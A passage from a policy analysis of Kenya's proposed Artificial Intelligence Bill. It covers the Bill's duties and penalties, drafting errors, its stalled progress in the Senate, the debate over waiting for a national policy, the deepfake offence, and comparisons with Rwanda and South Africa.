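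- get consent from anyone whose image, voice or likeness it generated or altered, and label the result as AI-generated.

Suppliers would also send the Commissioner a yearly compliance report, and the public could see the parts that weren't confidential. The Bill already includes the human rights assessment that CIPESA wants the government to add to the draft policy, which makes the Bill stronger than the policy on this point.

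The duty to keep records would be a serious problem for small companies. Suppose three engineers in Eldoret adapt a free language model to answer farmers' questions about pests. Agriculture is one of the critical sectors, so their service could be high-risk. They would then have to keep the model's training datasets, which its original developer never gave them. Ngugi (2026), in *AI Bill Moves to Senate Committee as Public Input Window Opens*, raised this problem for developers who adapt other people's models. Parliament could solve it by limiting the duty to data the company holds.

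Other duties would apply whatever a system's level of risk. Anyone who supplied or deployed an AI system would have to disclose its purpose, its limits, how far it automates decisions and what they had done about bias. If the system was "likely to impact employment", they would also need a workforce impact assessment and plans for measures such as retraining. The Bill has no exemption for small businesses, so a bakery that used a chatbot to take orders might have to do all of this.

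One clause probably has the opposite effect to the one Nyamu intended. It requires the "user" of a system that makes significant automated decisions to offer human intervention and a way to contest those decisions. But the Bill defines a user as anyone who interacts with a system or is affected by it. Read literally, the clause would require a woman whose loan application was refused by software to provide these safeguards herself. The drafters almost certainly meant the lender to provide them.

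### The penalties

| Offence | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- |
| Operating a banned system | Sh5 million, two years in prison, or both |
| Deploying a high-risk system without a risk assessment or safeguards | Sh5 million, two years in prison, or both |
| Skipping a workforce assessment or breaking sandbox conditions | Sh5 million, two years in prison, or both |
| Public-sector use that breaks the Act and harms the public's benefits or rights | Sh5 million, two years in prison, or both |
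| Harmful use of a person's likeness without consent | Sh5 million, two years in prison, or both |
| Failing to make the required disclosures | Sh1 million, six months in prison, or both |
| Breaching ethical guidelines in a way that causes harm, bias or discrimination | Sh1 million, six months in prison, or both |
| Obstructing the Commissioner's office | Sh1 million, six months in prison, or both |

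Directors and officers who knew about a company's offence and didn't take reasonable care to prevent it would be guilty too.

Ngugi's October article gives the maximum fine as Sh5 million "or a percentage of annual turnover". The Bill's text and the digest include the Sh5 million but not the percentage. The Commissioner's office could also impose administrative fines under regulations, and a minister might use those regulations to introduce a turnover-based fine later.

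A fine set as a share of turnover would arguably be fairer. Sh5 million is about $39,000, which could close the Eldoret startup but would be negligible for a large American AI company. Prison terms have a similar problem, since Kenyan police can arrest a founder in Eldoret far more easily than an executive in California.

Oraro describes the ethical guidelines as non-binding best practice, but breaking them could lead to six months in prison if somebody suffered harm or discrimination. Companies would therefore have to treat them as law, so the firm's view that the punishments are reasonable and proportionate is hard to accept for the guidelines.

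The penalties might also be hard to enforce as written. The offences are in clause 35, but the penalties refer to offences under section 34, which only tells public bodies to comply with the Act. A defence lawyer could argue that the offences carry no penalty. The budget clause also gives the "Data Commissioner" a say over the new office's reserve funds, which suggests that someone copied it from the Data Protection Act. Senators could easily correct both mistakes, but the errors are signs that the text needed more work.

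### How far the Bill has got

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 19 February 2026 | Publication of the Bill |
| 2 April 2026 | First reading in the Senate |
| 2 May 2026 | Deadline for the ICT committee's report |
| 5 May 2026 | Last day for public comments |
| 16 October 2026 | Ngugi reports that the committee has rejected the Bill |
| 4 December 2026 | Whitehead reports the committee's advice to wait for a national policy |

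At a first reading, senators only receive a bill, and a committee then studies it. This committee took comments until three days after its own deadline, so it was likely to report late. On the day of the first reading, another senator, Karungo Thang'wa, gave notice of a motion on promoting AI and innovation policy (Senate of Kenya, 2026).

In October the committee objected that the penalties were too harsh and the rules too heavy for a young industry. The advice to wait for a policy before legislating appeared seven weeks later, in Whitehead's report. The committee may have decided in October and sent the Senate a formal report afterwards. Its report doesn't appear to be public, so it is unclear whether the senators considered amending the Bill. It is also unclear whether the Cabinet's adoption of the current draft policy would satisfy them.

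The full Senate doesn't seem to have acted on the advice. In August, Mzalendo's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026), a page on a Kenyan site that tracks Parliament, showed the Bill awaiting its second reading, with no recorded vote. No vote has been reported since. The Senate has adjourned until February 2027, according to Tupikova's *Kenya Senate Defers Motion to Annul Six Gambling Regulations* (2026).

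The AI Bill is still before the Senate because a committee can't reject a bill on its own. Senators could vote it down at second reading or pass it despite the committee's recommendation. Nyamu could also withdraw it and introduce a shorter version. But the Bill will lapse if it hasn't become law when Parliament's term ends at the August 2027 election. That leaves about six months for the remaining Senate stages, the National Assembly and the President's assent.

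The National Assembly could be a further obstacle. Under the constitution, only that house can introduce money bills, which include bills that place charges on public funds. Its members could argue that a bill creating a publicly funded office is a money bill.

### The case for a policy first

The best reason to wait is that an Act is harder to change than a policy. If Parliament created a Commissioner in March and the Cabinet adopted a policy with an AI Council in June, the government would have to amend a new law or run two overlapping bodies. Finishing the policy first would let ministers and Parliament agree on one set of institutions. Kambua reported that CIPESA also wants the government to harmonise the Strategy, the policy and the Bill, although CIPESA didn't ask Parliament to stop work.

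The Strategy also supports waiting, since it puts a policy and soft rules before an Act. But its wording can also be used to support the Bill. EY took it to mean that regulation would come gradually as more of the economy adopts AI, and called the Bill a significant step in that process. The government also departed from the Strategy's sequence when Kabogo promised an AI Bill in March 2025.

Ngugi describes Kenya's AI industry as startups that adapt open-source tools and have thin margins and little access to capital. Citizen Digital's *Senate Bill seeks establishment of AI Commissioner office with Ksh.5M fine* cites a Microsoft report that put AI usage in Kenya at 8.1% in January 2026. Usage this low suggests that officials still have little experience of how Kenyans use AI, so early rules could address the wrong problems.

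The Standard's *Inside Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill* mentions M-Pesa, the mobile money service that changed how millions of Kenyans pay and save. M-Pesa is a good example for those who want to wait, because the Central Bank let it start in 2007 and Parliament passed a payment systems law only in 2011. But the Central Bank monitored M-Pesa throughout those four years, and AI has no equivalent supervisor in Kenya. The example therefore supports flexible rules better than it supports having no regulator.

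Vellum's *Examining Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges* reports that other critics in technology policy found the Bill premature and too influenced by the EU's risk-based approach. The second objection is a weak argument for preferring the draft policy, which also takes a risk-based approach.

The Bill provides for sandboxes that give priority to national needs, so a critic quoted by The Standard exaggerated in saying that it "does nothing to help us innovate". But the Bill offers companies no money or computing power, both of which the draft policy promises.

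In *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2027*, a University of Nairobi briefing paper, Latif (2026) suggests that the Bill addresses AI's effects on individuals but overlooks its effects on the country. Dependence on foreign models and chips is probably the clearest example. The draft policy has a theme on this dependence, but most of it concerns investment, which a regulatory Act couldn't provide.

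### The case for a law now

Supporters of legislation argue that AI can already cause harm. Software helps decide who gets a loan, a job or medical care, and Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Introduces an AI Bill That Proposes an AI Commissioner*, points to the lack of AI rules for such decisions. Data protection law already covers some of these decisions, so the gap is narrower than Ngugi's point implies.

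The 8.1% figure is also a poor measure of how many Kenyans AI affects. A market trader who has never used a chatbot may still have a credit score generated by a model. Monyango argues in *Inside Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill and the fight for accountability* that institutions must remain accountable for decisions like credit scoring and shouldn't be able to blame an algorithm.

A policy can't give the trader a right to sue or an inspector the power to enter an office. It is also unclear how long she would have to wait, because the policy has missed its June target and has no new date. If an Act had to wait until the Cabinet adopted the policy, a new Parliament would almost certainly have to write it, and the Act might not take effect before 2028.

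Some politicians outside the Senate also want action. Capital FM's *Kiarie seeks tougher safeguards as AI takes root in Kenya* (2026) reported on September talks about whether existing laws were enough for AI. John Kiarie, a member of the National Assembly, called for stronger protection. A future bill could therefore start in that house, which would also avoid the dispute over money bills.

Defenders of the Bill can fairly answer the complaint about timing as it applies to high-risk systems. The definition of a high-risk system depends on regulations, so the heaviest duties would have little effect until a minister had written those regulations, with the usual public participation. The Cabinet Secretary would also have to review the Act every three years. But the disclosure duties don't depend on the risk classes and could apply to the bakery from the first day.

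The committee was right to reject this text but seems to have gone too far in recommending that all AI legislation wait. Senators could have cut the prison terms for paperwork failures, exempted small companies from most duties and corrected the mistakes. They could also have kept a much shorter law that required human review of important automated decisions. Such a law wouldn't conflict with the draft policy, which promises the same protection. If the Senate decides to wait, it should set a date after which it will take up legislation whether or not the policy is ready.

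### Deepfakes and political speech

The dispute over free expression is mainly about one offence. The Bill would make it a crime to create or share AI-generated content that uses a person's image, voice or likeness without explicit consent, if the content causes or is likely to cause "harm, misinformation, defamation or infringement of privacy".

HapaKenya (2026) reported that technology experts, lawyers and civil society groups found several of the Bill's clauses too vague or punitive and feared for digital rights. Under the likeness offence, for example, a cartoonist could face two years in prison for making an AI video of the President selling State House to a foreign investor, if the President hadn't consented to the video and a prosecutor argued that it was likely to misinform people. Anyone who forwarded the video on WhatsApp could face the same sentence.

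The Bill's reference to defamation is a particular problem because it would bring back prison sentences for defamation in AI-generated content. The High Court struck down criminal defamation in *Jacqueline Okuta v Attorney General* (2017), ruling that prison was a disproportionate punishment for damaging someone's reputation.

The strongest reply is that deepfakes can also damage democracy. iAfrica linked the Bill to worries about manipulated material before future elections. If a fake recording of a candidate withdrawing spread the night before the vote, a civil case two years later wouldn't help her. iAfrica also reported that the High Court issued an order on 6 February in response to an urgent petition about the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI. The petitioners argued that the lack of safeguards threatened rights such as privacy and equality, so concern for rights is also a reason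 to legislate.

The offence requires both a lack of consent and actual or likely harm, and regulations may create exceptions for "legitimate uses of image manipulation". But the Cabinet Secretary would write those exceptions, and satirists mock Cabinet secretaries. Parliament should put exceptions for satire, commentary and news reporting in the Act itself, and limit the crime to people who intend to deceive or humiliate. These changes would protect the cartoonist but still allow a prison sentence for someone who faked the candidate's withdrawal.

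### The Act that the draft policy promises

The draft policy promises its own AI Act, but CIPESA pointed out that the draft doesn't acknowledge the similar Bill already before the Senate, Kambua reported.

The drafters must have known about the Bill, which had been public for five months when the ministry released the draft. Two weeks before the release, *Kenya's AI Policy, As the Government Sees It* (Ngugi, 2026) described the government as building AI policy through a dedicated Bill and tighter cybercrime law. The ministry may have preferred to write its own bill, or the drafters may have followed the Strategy's list of steps. In either case, they could still have added a sentence about what should happen to Nyamu's Bill.

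The omission matters because the two texts overlap but differ on important points:

| Matter | AI Bill | Draft policy and its future Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main body | A Commissioner who enforces the law | A Council that coordinates |
| Public register | High-risk systems | Systems that government bodies use |
| Human rights assessment | Compulsory for high-risk systems | CIPESA is asking for one |
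| Systems already in use | No transition period | Two or three years to assess them |
| Compensation for harm | No specific rules | A future law would divide liability |
| Data workers | No specific protection | Standards on pay, contracts and mental health |

A hospital that bought diagnostic software in 2025 couldn't plan for both the draft policy and the Bill. Under the draft policy, it would probably have three years to assess the software. The Bill requires an assessment "before deployment", which is impossible for software already in use, and includes no alternative.

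If the Senate drops the Bill, the duplication disappears, but the useful parts of the text might be lost too. The ministry could avoid that by using the Bill as a starting point for the promised Act. The compulsory human rights assessment, the published shortlist for the Commissioner and the review every three years are worth keeping. The comments sent to the Senate committee would also save the ministry some work, since they already deal with specific clauses.

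### Rwanda and South Africa

Rwanda and South Africa both chose to write a policy before a law, with very different results so far.

| | Kenya | Rwanda | South Africa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National AI policy | Draft, July 2026 | Approved in April 2023 | Draft, April 2026 |
| When the Cabinet acts | After public comment | Approved the policy in 2023 | Before public comment |
| General AI law | Bill in the Senate | None known | None known |
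| Position in December 2026 | Awaiting a final text | Policy in place | Draft withdrawn, with a new one due in 2027 |

Rwanda's Cabinet approved a National Artificial Intelligence Policy in April 2023, about 18 months after a data protection law came into force. The policy focuses on skills, computing, data and the use of AI in public services, and includes plans for a Responsible AI Office in the ICT ministry. Rwanda doesn't appear to have passed a general AI law since then.

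Both sides in Kenya could cite Rwanda's example. Rwanda has been able to pursue AI projects under one plan, without a long fight over regulation. But its finished policy hasn't led quickly to binding rules, so a Kenyan law may not follow soon after the Cabinet adopts the draft.

South Africa's Cabinet approved a draft AI policy for public comment, and the government published it on 10 April 2026 with a deadline of 10 June, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). The public had two months to comment, compared with two weeks in Kenya. Within weeks of publication, the news outlet News24 found that several of the academic journals cited in the draft didn't exist.

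Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, withdrew the draft on 26 April, saying the failure had compromised its credibility. SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026) reports that the Cabinet approved the withdrawal in June so that officials could rework the text. ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) attributes the invented references to AI and dates the formal withdrawal notice to 12 June, two days after comments would have closed.

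In September Malatsi promised a new draft by March 2027, according to Schutters (2026) in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*. The public will not see it before then, and Whitehead (2026) reported in *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* that the Cabinet must first approve the text for comment. A careless reference list has therefore delayed South Africa's AI policy by about a year.

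Kenya's order of steps is safer in this respect because its ministry asked for comments before taking the draft to the Cabinet, so the public could find mistakes before ministers endorsed the text. There is no report of invented sources in the Kenyan draft. But South Africa's experience shows how easily a policy can be delayed by a year, and under the Senate committee's advice, any delay to Kenya's policy would also delay its AI law.
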